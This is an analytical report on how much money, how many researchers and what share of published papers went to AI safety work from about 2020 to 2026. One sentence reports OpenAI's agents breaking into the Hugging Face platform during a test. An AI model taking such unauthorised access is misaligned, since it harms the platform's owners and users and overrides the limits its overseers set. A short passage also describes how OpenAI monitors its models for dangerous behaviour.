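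A later estimate also suggests higher spending. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, adapted Leech's method to a stricter definition and got an average of 580 full-time technical researchers, compared with 267 when he used McAleese's list. If the 313 extra people were academics who cost $100,000 each, they would add $31 million a year. But Hilton's 90% interval ran from 125 to 1,848 researchers, so there may be no extra people to count. For the narrow definition, the evidence allows little more precision than a range from $1 million to a few tens of millions.

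Todd accepted Leech's central point but replied that most problems get help from neighbouring fields. Counting this help makes AI safety look less neglected than pandemic prevention only if AI safety gets proportionally more of it. So a comparison that counts university work on robustness should also count general research on viruses.

### Government programmes

The sums that governments announce often cover several years or several purposes. The US National Science Foundation's AI safety programme is a fairly clear case. The agency planned to award $10 million in each of 2023 and 2024, and universities and American non-profits could apply. It sought proposals for better ways to monitor systems in unfamiliar conditions and to work out the internal logic of trained models. These topics fit the broad definition of safety, and many existential risk researchers also work on them.

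Taxpayers contributed $15 million of the $20 million, or $7.5 million a year, and Open Philanthropy contributed the rest. McAleese's estimate of $11 million for universities and public science in 2023 is the programme's full $10 million for the year plus his $1 million guess. Excluding Open Philanthropy's share lowers the estimate to about $8.5 million. The National Science Foundation's yearly budget for computer science was about $1 billion, so it spent less than 1% of that on the programme.

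British funding was larger and had broader purposes. In 2022 the country's main public research funder announced £117 million for centres that train doctoral students in AI, enough for at least 500 students. McAleese lists responsible and trustworthy AI as one of seven priority areas, alongside subjects such as health, farming and defence. An equal split would give it about £17 million, or at most about £4 million ($5 million) a year, because doctoral funding lasts four years. The actual split may have been quite different, and little of the work would meet the narrow definition.

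On 24 April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, to work on the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. The £100 million was worth about $125 million at the time, more than the donors together gave to AI safety that year. McAleese described the taskforce but left it out of his summary of yearly funding.

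Leaving out the taskforce's money makes government spending look too small, but counting all of it in 2023 would be a worse mistake. The taskforce started in spring and had to hire people and buy computing before it could spend much. If it had spent the money evenly over three years, the yearly figure would be about $42 million, more than McAleese's estimate for the four companies. It is also unclear how much of the money fits the narrow definition, because McAleese expected the taskforce to work on regulation, international coordination and communicating the risks.

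The British government later announced another £8.5 million in AI safety grants, probably to be paid in 2025. The grants went to outside researchers, so they are easier to classify than the cost of running a government institute, which may also advise ministers and test models for security risks.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Companies also made public promises. The best known is in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023. OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to find out within four years how to keep AI systems much more intelligent than people under human control. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models.

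OpenAI promised 20% of the computing it had "secured to date" in July 2023. Because its total supply kept growing, this was much less than a fifth of all its computing. Kahn's sources also said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the computing in the fourth year.

If OpenAI used one unit of computing in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 15 units over the four years. If it promised 20% of the first year's amount each year, that would total 0.8 units, about 5% of all the computing it used. If it promised 5% of the first year's amount each year, that would total 0.2 units, or just over 1%.

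Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage held back more ambitious ideas. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or shares. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

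In April 2026 Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware. On the most generous reading of the promise, a share that small would have been acceptable in the early years if a larger one followed by the fourth, but OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months. OpenAI had said it expected many teams to contribute, so it might still have argued that their work counted. Without a published method of counting, outsiders could not have checked that either.

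OpenAI's pledge is of very little use for estimating spending in 2023, because adding a fifth of the company's computing costs to McAleese's total would count resources that the team apparently never got.

Two smaller promises came with dollar amounts. On 25 October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a $10 million safety fund. The fund was mainly for new ways to evaluate models, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. On 14 December OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants for academics, students, non-profits and independent researchers. Both funds support people outside the companies, so they don't overlap with McAleese's estimate for in-house teams. With so little of the year left, most of the $20 million must have reached researchers in 2024 or later.

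### Company disclosures in 2026

By 2026 the largest AI companies had begun to publish some numbers about their safety work, mostly percentages. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of the computing the company used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July.

Anthropic's 6% figure is more useful than a promise because it describes computing the company had already used. For every $1 billion a year that Anthropic spends on research computing, 6% would be $60 million, almost twice McAleese's 2023 estimate for four companies. But the figure covers one week in July, which may not be typical, and Anthropic itself decided which projects counted as safety. It also leaves out salaries.

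OpenAI reported that the number of workweeks its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. The increase came partly from new staff and partly from researchers who moved over from other work. It accelerated after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. No other major research area at the company gained as many workweeks. However, the growth rate does not show how large the effort is.

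A second figure of 20% from OpenAI is easy to confuse with the 2023 pledge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported the company's estimate of the extra computing needed to monitor its most advanced models for dangerous behaviour. Detectors that use little computing check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and AI agents investigate anything suspicious. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20% is relative to the computing used by the monitored activity and varies with the workload, so it does not mean that OpenAI was devoting a fifth of its chips, budget or researchers to safety.

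Monitoring adds 5% to OpenAI's computing bill if a quarter of the company's computing is monitored, and 10% if half is. Whether this money belongs in a total for safety research is debatable. Monitoring reduces the chance of an accident, so it belongs at the widest of the three funding levels. But much of the money is a running cost of using powerful models, and it will rise as OpenAI uses them more, even if nobody learns anything new about making them safe.

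## How many people worked on AI safety?

A headcount can include safety researchers at OpenAI, who don't appear in grant records but can be found through their papers and perhaps a team page. Two people made careful estimates for 2022. In September 2022, McAleese counted about 300 technical researchers, who run machine learning experiments or work on theory, and 100 non-technical researchers, who study policy and governance. In January 2023, Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours published an estimate of about 400 people. McAleese's list was one of Hilton's three sources, so the two estimates aren't independent.

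### Guesses before the counts

Earlier estimates were mostly single round numbers, several of which McAleese collected in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. A Vox article put the number of technical researchers at about 50 in 2020, and a presentation put it at fewer than 100 in 2021. Two forum posts from 2022 gave 100 to 200 and about 150. Todd estimated on Twitter that there were about ten groups with ten researchers each, up from about 30 people in 2017. He later revised his figure to 300, saying that he had written the first one off the top of his head and missed a year of growth. He thought 300 was more likely to be too high than too low.

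The estimates rose sixfold, from 50 in 2020 to 300 in 2022, partly because the field grew. Nine organisations on McAleese's list, including Anthropic and Redwood Research, opened in 2021 or 2022. Together they had 69 researchers, which accounts for just over a quarter of the increase. Older groups also hired people, but much of the remainder probably comes from later estimators making longer lists.

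McAleese also cites a figure of 450 people working on AI safety in 2021 among the effective altruism movement's roughly 2,000 "highly engaged" members. This is more than he found in the whole field a year later. The 450 may include managers, recruiters and people new to the subject, whom a count of researchers would leave out.

### McAleese's list of organisations

McAleese listed every organisation he knew of and estimated how many full-time equivalent researchers each one had. He preferred team pages. Where those were missing or vague, he asked people at the organisation, counted the names on safety publications, or looked at LinkedIn. The table shows his largest technical entries and both totals.

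| Entry | Researchers (FTE) | McAleese's range |
|---|---|---|
| "Other" | 80 | 15–150 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 25 | 5–50 |
| DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 |
| 17 smaller entries | 117 | 64–208 |
| **Technical total** | **277** | **99–558** |
| **Non-technical total** | **86** | **41–203** |

The exact sum is 363, which McAleese rounded to 400. The rounding adds 10%, a small amount compared with the range.

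The "Other" category makes up 29% of the technical total. It covers people who posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety work, but did not work at any listed organisation. They included independent researchers, doctoral and master's students, and trainees in programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. If these people spent half their time on safety on average, the technical total would drop from 277 to 237.

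The company figures are also rough. McAleese had low confidence in his figure for Anthropic, and he revised his estimates of team sizes within a year. His 2022 estimate of 20 people each at DeepMind and OpenAI is at the top of the range he used in his 2023 model of company spending, while his estimate of 15 at Anthropic is near the bottom. These differences nearly cancel out, and using the 2022 headcounts with the 2023 costs per person gives $32 million for the four companies, the same as his published estimate.

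A headcount also treats all researchers as equally productive. McAleese looked at how often people posted on the Alignment Forum and found that the data roughly fitted Lotka's law, a formula for how output varies within a research field:

number of people with X posts = C / X^n

C is the number of people with one post, and n sets how quickly the number of people falls as the number of posts per person rises. He used C = 80 and n = 2.3, which gives about 16 people with two posts and 6 with three. On this model, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of posts if the newcomers include the same share of prolific writers. The model does not measure the quality of the posts.

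### What readers corrected

Readers disputed many of the entries, and the published totals reflect several rounds of changes. Thomas Kwa pointed out that McAleese had counted Alignment Forum authors as a separate group, although most worked at organisations elsewhere on the list. Among the year's top authors, Paul Christiano worked at the Alignment Research Center, Eliezer Yudkowsky at MIRI and Victoria Krakovna at DeepMind. Kwa found four or five such duplicates among eight names.

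McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in the previous six months and made a new list by hand. The new number was larger because the "Other" entry now included students and trainees. The table he used to model the field's growth, further down his post, still has an older entry of 50 for the Alignment Forum. It also has 30 researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and 15 at MIRI, which he had cut to 25 and 10 in the main count.

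The non-technical list, which first added up to 93, changed more. A reader called Mauricio argued for about 55, mainly because several policy centres had few people working on AI safety. Two organisations that McAleese had credited with 15 researchers between them seemed to have no full-time non-technical researchers, and McAleese deleted both. The website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk listed many advisers and affiliates but only about three research staff. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also in Cambridge, had five people on the relevant page, one of whom was already counted at the first centre. McAleese cut the two centres' entries to 3 and 4.

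McAleese did not accept every correction. He kept his figure of 10 for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology because it had a core group of about five and 20 to 30 others, and about half of its 20-odd publications that year dealt with AI governance. Readers also pointed out people he had missed, such as eight at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. After all the additions and deletions, his total fell only from 93 to 86. The two totals are similar despite a lot of disagreement about who belongs in the count, and Mauricio's 55 is at least as defensible for the narrow definition.

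### The AI Watch database

Hilton's original figure of 300 came from AI Watch, a website that Issa Rice began building in October 2017 to track people and organisations connected with AI safety. Rice wrote that it had "no firm criteria for inclusion". He looked for people who had published something new on the subject, such as a paper or a couple of blog posts. He also added office managers at safety organisations. When he couldn't tell which employees of an AI company worked on safety, he added all of them.

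This last rule has a large effect at the biggest companies. As of June 2024, AI Watch listed 363 people under OpenAI, more than Hilton's original estimate for the whole field. Users have to guess how many of them worked on safety. Contributors had not categorised 8,139 of the database's 9,061 positions by subject or by their relation to AI safety.

About two-thirds of the positions had no end date. Some of those people were still in their jobs, but others had left without anyone recording it, so a count for 2022 can include former staff. People with jobs at more than one organisation can also be counted more than once, as with Paul Christiano, who had entries at ten organisations.

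Other gaps make the number too low. In November 2022 a reader of McAleese's post found that AI Watch lacked several active researchers, including John Wentworth and Mark Xu. Many of the missing researchers were mentors at MATS. He also couldn't find Conjecture, Apart Research, the Alignment Research Center or the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Alignment Research Center was in the database by June 2024, so someone may have added it later. The reader thought it strange that the most visible introductions to the field relied on such an incomplete source.

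### Hilton's three estimates

Hilton explained his new figure in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (2023). He counted full-time equivalents and tried to include only time spent on existential risks. He left out engineers who build AI systems mainly for other purposes, even if safety researchers might use those systems. He made three separate estimates of the number of technical and governance staff. The table gives his averages, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

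| Input | Technical | Governance and strategy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 |
| Leech's method, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 |
| McAleese's list, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 |
| **Geometric mean** | **312** | **107** | **419** |

To get the geometric mean of three numbers, you multiply them together and take the cube root:

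technical: ∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312

governance: ∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107

The sum is 419, which Hilton rounded to 400. Technical staff make up about three-quarters of the total. Ordinary averages would give 348 and 111, or 459 in total. The geometric mean is lower because it gives less weight to unusually high estimates such as 580. Using it is sensible when the estimates may be wrong by a factor of two or three.

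Only the first input comes entirely from AI Watch. For each organisation, Hilton looked at how many staff and researchers the database listed, both in total and in 2022, and judged how many worked directly on existential risk. For the third input, he made small changes to McAleese's categories, which lowered the technical count from 277 to 267 and the non-technical count from 86 to 81.

The second input combines a list of specialist organisations with a guess about universities. Hilton adjusted Leech's estimate of the share of academic work that was relevant to fit his own stricter definition, and added some academics from outside computer science. A small change in that share changes the result a lot, because each additional 0.1% of Leech's 84,000 to 103,000 computer scientists adds 84 to 103 people.

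Leech's list of specialists also had problems. A reader later noticed that he had counted 34 people at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), whose AI safety group had four members, and 41 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which had a staff of 24. Leech replied that the numbers were out of date. He had included doctoral students at CHAI and research scholars in an FHI programme he expected to grow.

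The three inputs share some evidence. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* lists AI Watch among its sources, with a raw count of 778 people and a warning about false positives. All three inputs depend on public lists of roughly the same organisations, and Hilton decided in each case who counted. If his definition was too strict, all three estimates were too low, and averaging them could not correct that.

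The two lowest sums, 347 and 348, are close partly by luck. Hilton classed 56% of the people as technical when he used AI Watch and 77% when he used McAleese's list. The estimate from McAleese's list has 71 more technical researchers and 70 fewer governance staff, so the differences nearly cancel in the total.

Leaving out any one input still gives a total in the hundreds: about 340 people without Leech's method, about 460 without McAleese's list, and about 480 without AI Watch.

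Hilton's 90% interval for the total was 200 to 1,000. To combine the separate intervals, he assumed that each estimate had a roughly lognormal distribution, so it was as likely to be too high by a factor of two as too low by the same factor. If the three inputs shared all their errors, the combined limits would be the geometric means of the separate limits, or about 146 and 1,083 after adding technical and governance staff. If the errors were independent, the limits would be roughly 220 and 715. Hilton's interval is closer to the first, which seems right given how much the inputs overlap.

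He also estimated that about 800 people had complementary roles, such as administration. He calculated the ratio of staff to researchers at organisations with enough data in AI Watch and applied it to the whole field. The average was 770, but the interval ran from 2 to 2,357, so we learn almost nothing from it. Including these people would still greatly change the estimate of spending per person. Donors, companies and public science funders spent roughly $120 million in 2023. That is $300,000 for each of 400 researchers, the same as McAleese's cost per person at Conjecture, but $100,000 each if the 800 others are included.

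### Why 300 became 400

On 19 December 2022, 80,000 Hours raised the estimate in its guide from 300 to 400. Both figures describe 2022. Hilton wrote that the change was meant to be a better estimate and did not reflect a notable change in the number of researchers.

The table of inputs shows why the estimate rose from 300 to 419. Hilton's new estimate from the AI Watch database was 347, up from 300 when he used the same database more roughly. Adding McAleese's list barely changed the total. The rest of the increase, from about 350 to 419, comes from including Leech's method, which makes a large allowance for universities.

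The old estimate took Hilton three or four hours and the new one about two days. He didn't think further work would be worthwhile, because the field would seem highly neglected with either 300 or 400 people. That is a good reason to stop if the aim is to advise people on careers, but the two estimates are too rough to calculate a growth rate from.

### The 2025 recount

McAleese (2025) counted again in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, posted on 27 September, and found about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents. He found organisations with Google's AI research tool and ordinary searches, then looked at team pages, LinkedIn and publications. He described each final number as an intuitive guess.

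The first version counted Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A reader asked whether one entry covered the core team and the other volunteers at its research competitions. McAleese said it was a mistake and replaced both entries with one of 30. The corrected list has 629 technical staff, or 604 without three groups that had closed. His table still shows the old total of 645, although the original rows add up to 649. The rounded figure of 600 is the same in every case.

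More serious problems arise when we compare 600 with the 277 he found in 2022. Matching the organisations in the two lists divides the 604 people into groups:

| Where the technical staff of 2025 worked | FTE |
|---|---|
| Organisations on the 2022 technical list | 223 |
| Organisations that already existed in 2022 but had no entry on that list | 143 |
| Organisations that started later | 238 |

The organisations in the top row had 195 researchers in 2022, so they grew by only 14% overall. Some of them closed, while others expanded a lot, such as Anthropic, which went from 15 researchers to 40. Much of the field's growth came from new organisations such as METR, which tests what AI models can do.

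The 143 people in the middle row suggest that the 2022 count was too low. The technical total for 2022 would have been about 420 if their organisations had been just as large then and none of their staff had been counted under "Other". But some of them probably were counted there, and some of the organisations have grown since. A few of the organisations also fit the broad definition better than the narrow one. The Stanford Center for AI Safety has 20 of the 143 people, and Leech cited it in 2020 as an example of useful academic work that never mentioned highly advanced AI.

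The new list has no general "Other" entry, so it omits most independent researchers and students, who made up a large part of the 2022 total. A like-for-like figure for 2025 would be higher than 604.

The definition of non-technical work seems to have widened. The list includes 15 people each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which work on many social effects of AI. The entry for the Leverhulme Centre rose from 4 to 25. One of its researchers said perhaps a quarter of that work concerned the governance of very powerful AI, which would make the figure about 6. The European AI Office, which didn't exist in 2022, adds 50. So the increase from 86 to about 500 greatly overstates how much governance work in the narrow sense has grown.

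### What the recount implies for 2020 to 2023

McAleese also used the new list to estimate the field's size in earlier years. He assumed that each organisation had its 2025 staff from the day it opened. For example, he counted 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in every year since 2010. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 researchers then, while McAleese's estimate was more than 50. McAleese agreed that his method had made the number too high.

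In 2022 he assumed that each organisation grew steadily from nothing to its current size. The next table applies both assumptions to the 2025 list, so the columns differ only because of the assumption about growth.

| Year | Technical, constant size | Technical, steady growth | Non-technical, constant size | Non-technical, steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 154 | 70 | 227 | 80 |
| 2021 | 264 | 87 | 253 | 109 |
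| 2022 | 386 | 132 | 294 | 145 |
| 2023 | 522 | 218 | 382 | 195 |

Assuming constant size overstates the staff of most organisations, because they start small. Assuming steady growth probably understates the staff of those that hire quickly and then level off. It also gives new organisations no staff in their first year, so the British government's AI safety institute adds nothing to the 2023 count. The true number of technical researchers is probably between the two columns, and McAleese's original count of 277 for 2022 is near the middle.

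Even the lower column lists 145 non-technical staff in 2022, well above the 86 he counted at the time, which is further evidence of a wider definition. I would not use these columns to estimate narrow governance work without first removing the broader institutes.

Both assumptions imply that the number of technical researchers roughly tripled between 2020 and 2023. This ratio is more reliable than the totals, but it may be somewhat too high, because a list made in 2025 is likely to miss groups that had already disappeared. For example, Encultured AI, which had two researchers in the 2022 count, is absent from the 2025 list.

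McAleese also tested his 2022 model, which had predicted 484 technical staff in 2025, about 20% below the 604 he found. Part of the gap arose because in 2025 he found organisations he had overlooked in 2022, so the field may not have grown faster than he expected.

### Safety organisations and safety researchers

A researcher named Ben, from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, objected that McAleese's recount covered people who work at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. Some employees of these organisations do other things, but Ben expected the people missing from the count to outnumber them. He knew of many in universities, including some who work on safety nearly full-time but don't describe themselves as safety researchers. He also thought that the list lacked many Chinese groups, and that his own centre had about 18 technical full-time equivalents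 rather than the 10 McAleese had listed.

McAleese agreed with the main point. He said he was using the staff of safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. Someone who divides their time between testing language models for general ability and developing new safety methods would not appear in his total. He said he might add an "other" category to reduce the undercount.

Another reader estimated that the true number was 50% to 100% higher than McAleese's current count, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers in 2025. McAleese had repeatedly raised his figures for past years, which suggested that he tended to discover researchers only after they had been working for some time. The estimate assumed that this pattern would continue. McAleese's switch to constant staff sizes weakens the argument, because it also raised the earlier figures, for reasons unrelated to discovering new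 people.

No newer full count seems to have appeared by October 2026. At McAleese's fitted growth rate of 21% a year, there would be about 730 technical staff by then. Donors gave several times as much in 2025 as in 2024, so hiring may have sped up, but it can take a year or more after a grant is made for a new researcher to start work.

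## What share of published AI research was about safety?

A count of papers can include safety research done outside safety organisations. Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) made the best-known count. In April 2024, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. The next edition, *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025), reported about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, again about 2%.

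In a 2026 analysis of the leading machine learning conferences, by contrast, safety papers made up 0.3% of the total in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026.

### How ETO decides what counts

No journal or database keeps an authoritative list of safety research, so ETO wrote its own version of the broad definition and trained a program to apply it. The definition covers research on robustness, explainability and bias, and on monitoring AI systems and making their goals match human intentions. It also includes work on training the people who use AI, and on robots that cooperate with humans. ETO leaves out general improvements in accuracy, most research on privacy, and the use of AI to solve safety problems elsewhere, such as crime.

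ETO leaves out some work that the narrow definition would include. It doesn't normally count research agendas or studies of how AI might destabilise governments, and papers on public policy are less likely to qualify. Most of the governance researchers on McAleese's lists would therefore add little to ETO's total.

ETO also ignores why somebody wrote a paper, so robustness research counts as safety research whatever the motive. The *TAI safety bibliographic database*, a list of work on the safety of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to transform society), took motives into account. One of its compilers called a researcher's robustness papers "very borderline" because he thought people would have written them even if nobody had worried about transformative AI.

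To build the classifier, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. According to ETO's *Documentation*, other researchers at its parent centre independently marked 256 of the articles using the same written definition, and the two readings agreed 75% of the time.

ETO then wrote 83 simple rules for predicting whether an article was about safety. Most were based on particular words in the title or abstract, or on where and when the article appeared. ETO kept only rules whose predictions were right at least 74% of the time. Software combined these predictions into a provisional label for each article, including thousands that nobody had read. ETO trained a statistical model on the labels and ran it on the English-language AI articles in its database.

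In a test on articles that people had labeled, 73.1% of the articles the model selected were about safety, and it found 79.8% of all the safety articles. If the same rates held for the 30,000 articles it selected, roughly 21,900 of them would be about safety. Adding the safety articles it missed would bring the total to about 27,500, so the two kinds of error nearly cancel.

The real error could be larger. ETO took some of the hand-marked articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, where safety research is common. Safety research is rare in AI research as a whole, and a larger share of a classifier's selections are usually wrong when the topic is rare. If only half of the 30,000 articles were really about safety, the corrected number would be about 19,000, or 1.6% of AI research.

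ETO's database covers only articles with an English title or abstract, so it misses work published only in Chinese. It also lacks unpublished research from companies and armed forces. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the ten companies with the most safety articles, but the car parts maker Robert Bosch is, with 93.

### Why the share stayed near 2%

Researchers published more than four times as many AI safety articles in 2022 as in 2017, an increase of 315%. ETO's *The state of global AI research* counts about 1.2 million AI articles overall during those six years and puts their growth at 121%.

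Safety's share of published AI research therefore rose by almost 90% in five years. The headline figure doesn't show this because it combines all six years. The next table gives rough yearly numbers, assuming both totals grew at a steady rate.

| | 2017 | 2022 | All six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | 2,200 | 9,100 | 30,000 |
| All AI articles | 130,000 | 287,000 | 1.2 million |
| Safety's share | 1.7% | 3.2% | 2.5% |

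The pooled share of 2.5% is consistent with ETO's 2%, given how heavily ETO rounded its totals. The average safety article had 33 citations and the average AI article 16, so safety received about 5% of the citations, double its share of articles.

The share also varies between countries. Semafor, the news site that first reported ETO's result, put safety's share at 5% of AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021 and 1% of those by Chinese authors. If Chinese-language papers are similar to the English-language ones from China, including them would lower the world figure.

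Semafor also pointed out that ETO's parent centre had received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy. ETO's broad definition made safety look less neglected, since a narrow one would have given a share well below 2%. This is the opposite of the bias one might expect from a centre with that funder.

The rise from 30,000 to 45,000 articles between the two reports overstates a single year's growth. The second report drops 2017 and adds 2023, so if nothing else had changed, 2023 would need about 17,000 articles to explain the rise. ETO's growth rate for 2018 to 2023, 312%, suggests 12,000 to 14,000. The difference probably consists of older articles that reached the database late, which ETO warns can happen.

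Later changes make the editions even harder to compare. ETO's 2026 edition lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors for 2019 to 2024. The percentages in the previous edition imply about 13,500 for 2018 to 2023, when the field was smaller. American output is very unlikely to have fallen, so the lower count probably reflects the more accurate data on authors' affiliations that ETO mentions in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

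### Where "1 to 3%" comes from

A similar estimate reached a much wider audience in *Science*, where *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) said that "an estimated 1-3% of AI publications are on safety". The paper cited ETO's website and an earlier study from the same Georgetown centre.

The low end comes from the earlier study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022). Toner and Acharya used a map of science that groups papers into clusters according to which papers cite each other. They looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability (understanding the inner workings of a model) and reward learning (having a system learn what people want instead of following a written goal). A keyword search gave them 42 candidates, and they kept eight after reading samples of titles and abstracts. Those eight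 clusters held 15,197 papers, or 0.8% of the more than 1.9 million papers in all clusters made up mostly of AI papers.

That number could be too high or too low. Judging by Toner and Acharya's own samples, only about 12,500 of the papers in the eight clusters were relevant, which would reduce the share to 0.7%. But they did not search for work on bias, and they missed safety papers scattered through other clusters.

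They also found a ninth cluster, on the risks and future of AI, but left it out of the total because it was not mainly technical. It is the closest of the nine to the narrow definition. About 41% of its 1,268 papers seemed relevant to safety, or some 520 papers, which is 0.03% of the 1.9 million.

The high end is harder to trace, because neither source gives 3% as its main result. Bengio and colleagues consulted ETO's website in February 2024, two months before ETO announced its 2%. They may have used the share for a recent year, which is about 3% in the table above, or they may have allowed for error around 2%. Either way, the two ends of the range come from different definitions of safety, so 1 to 3% is not a margin of error around one measurement.

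### Papers at the three leading conferences

The conference figures come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a forum post that classified all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 onwards. Machine learning researchers consider these three conferences the most important places to publish, and each accepts only 20% to 30% of submissions.

A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class covered misaligned systems and the dangers of the most advanced AI, so much of the research that ETO counts as safety went into other classes.

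| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

From 2020 to 2023 the conferences accepted 206 safety papers out of 19,960, or 1.0%. Nine in ten of the study's safety papers date from 2024 or later, so the often-quoted totals are of little use for judging the earlier period.

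The study measures technical research almost exclusively. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by training models to behave as people intend, with 457. Only 26 papers deal with policy and governance, although McAleese classed nearly half of the field's staff in 2025 as non-technical.

### Why the two results differ

The 2% and 8.3% figures cover different years, so they are not directly comparable. ETO's *AI safety* page now covers 2019 to 2024, and its figures for American authors imply a world total of about 56,000 safety articles. The same calculation from ETO's data on AI as a whole gives about 1.85 million articles, so safety's share was about 3%. Over the same six years, the conferences accepted 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9%. This lower share is expected because the conference count uses a narrower definition.

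The share of papers that count as safety research depends heavily on whether the definition includes work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, such as a stop sign with stickers that make a car's camera read it as a speed limit. The largest cluster that Toner and Acharya found had 4,406 papers, almost all on this topic, and they classed 96% of them as relevant to safety. Yet the conference study counted only 35 safety papers for 2019 and 2020, when work on robustness was already growing fast. The language model must have put most papers on adversarial examples in another class.

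The choice of venues has the opposite effect. ETO counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, about a tenth of its AI total, and many other articles apply existing methods to practical problems. Such papers increase the total but add little to the safety count, and few of them would suit a conference on new machine learning methods. The conference study leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. According to the study, its results are best used as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning, not of the safety field as a whole.

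The two classifiers may also make different mistakes. ETO's model learned largely from keyword rules, so it may miss papers that use newer vocabulary. A language model can recognise an unfamiliar term from its context, but it may also wrongly count a paper whose abstract mentions safety only in passing. ETO published error rates for its model. The conference study instead provides its instructions to the language model and the model's reasoning for each paper, so a reader can check individual decisions but has no overall error rate. The study did not score papers for relevance to existential risk, because it found language models bad at judging it. Even its 1.0% for 2020 to 2023 may therefore include work that McAleese would have excluded.

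### Authors outside the safety organisations

The conference study also looked for links between the safety papers and a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A link could be an author's employer or a thank-you in the acknowledgements. About 600 of some 2,300 papers had one. Open Philanthropy is thanked in 120 papers and the Long-Term Future Fund, the donor thanked next most often, in 10.

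In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the authors could obtain had one, or 16%. Papers without a link rose from 4 to 804, about 85% of the growth. The authors estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

Counts based on organisations have therefore become less complete over time. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* made the same criticism in 2020 of estimates that left out research from outside effective altruism. The conference data suggest the problem was smaller then. About a third of the safety papers from before 2026 had a link, and the share was probably higher in the early years, though the 2020 share is based on only 26 papers and could easily be high or low by chance.

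These numbers can't be used to estimate how many researchers McAleese missed. A doctoral student who writes one safety paper and then returns to another subject adds a paper to the count but only a fraction of a full-time equivalent. A paper may also have two authors or ten. The data support the objection that many people work on safety outside safety organisations, but they don't show how much time those people spend on it.

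### What companies publish

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety*, a January 2026 blog post, applies a similar method to three companies. Its author collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index. The author then used a language model to classify each one, from its title alone, as safety, capabilities or something else. Curves fitted to each company's results show safety's share falling over time at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at DeepMind.

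The OpenAI trend is based on only 59 posts over ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post would change a typical year's share by 17 percentage points. Anthropic's share may have fallen because the company became more interested in publicising its products. Its safety research could have stayed the same size or grown while other posts became more frequent. DeepMind's index starts in 2023 and lists research papers, so its share isn't comparable with those of the company blogs.

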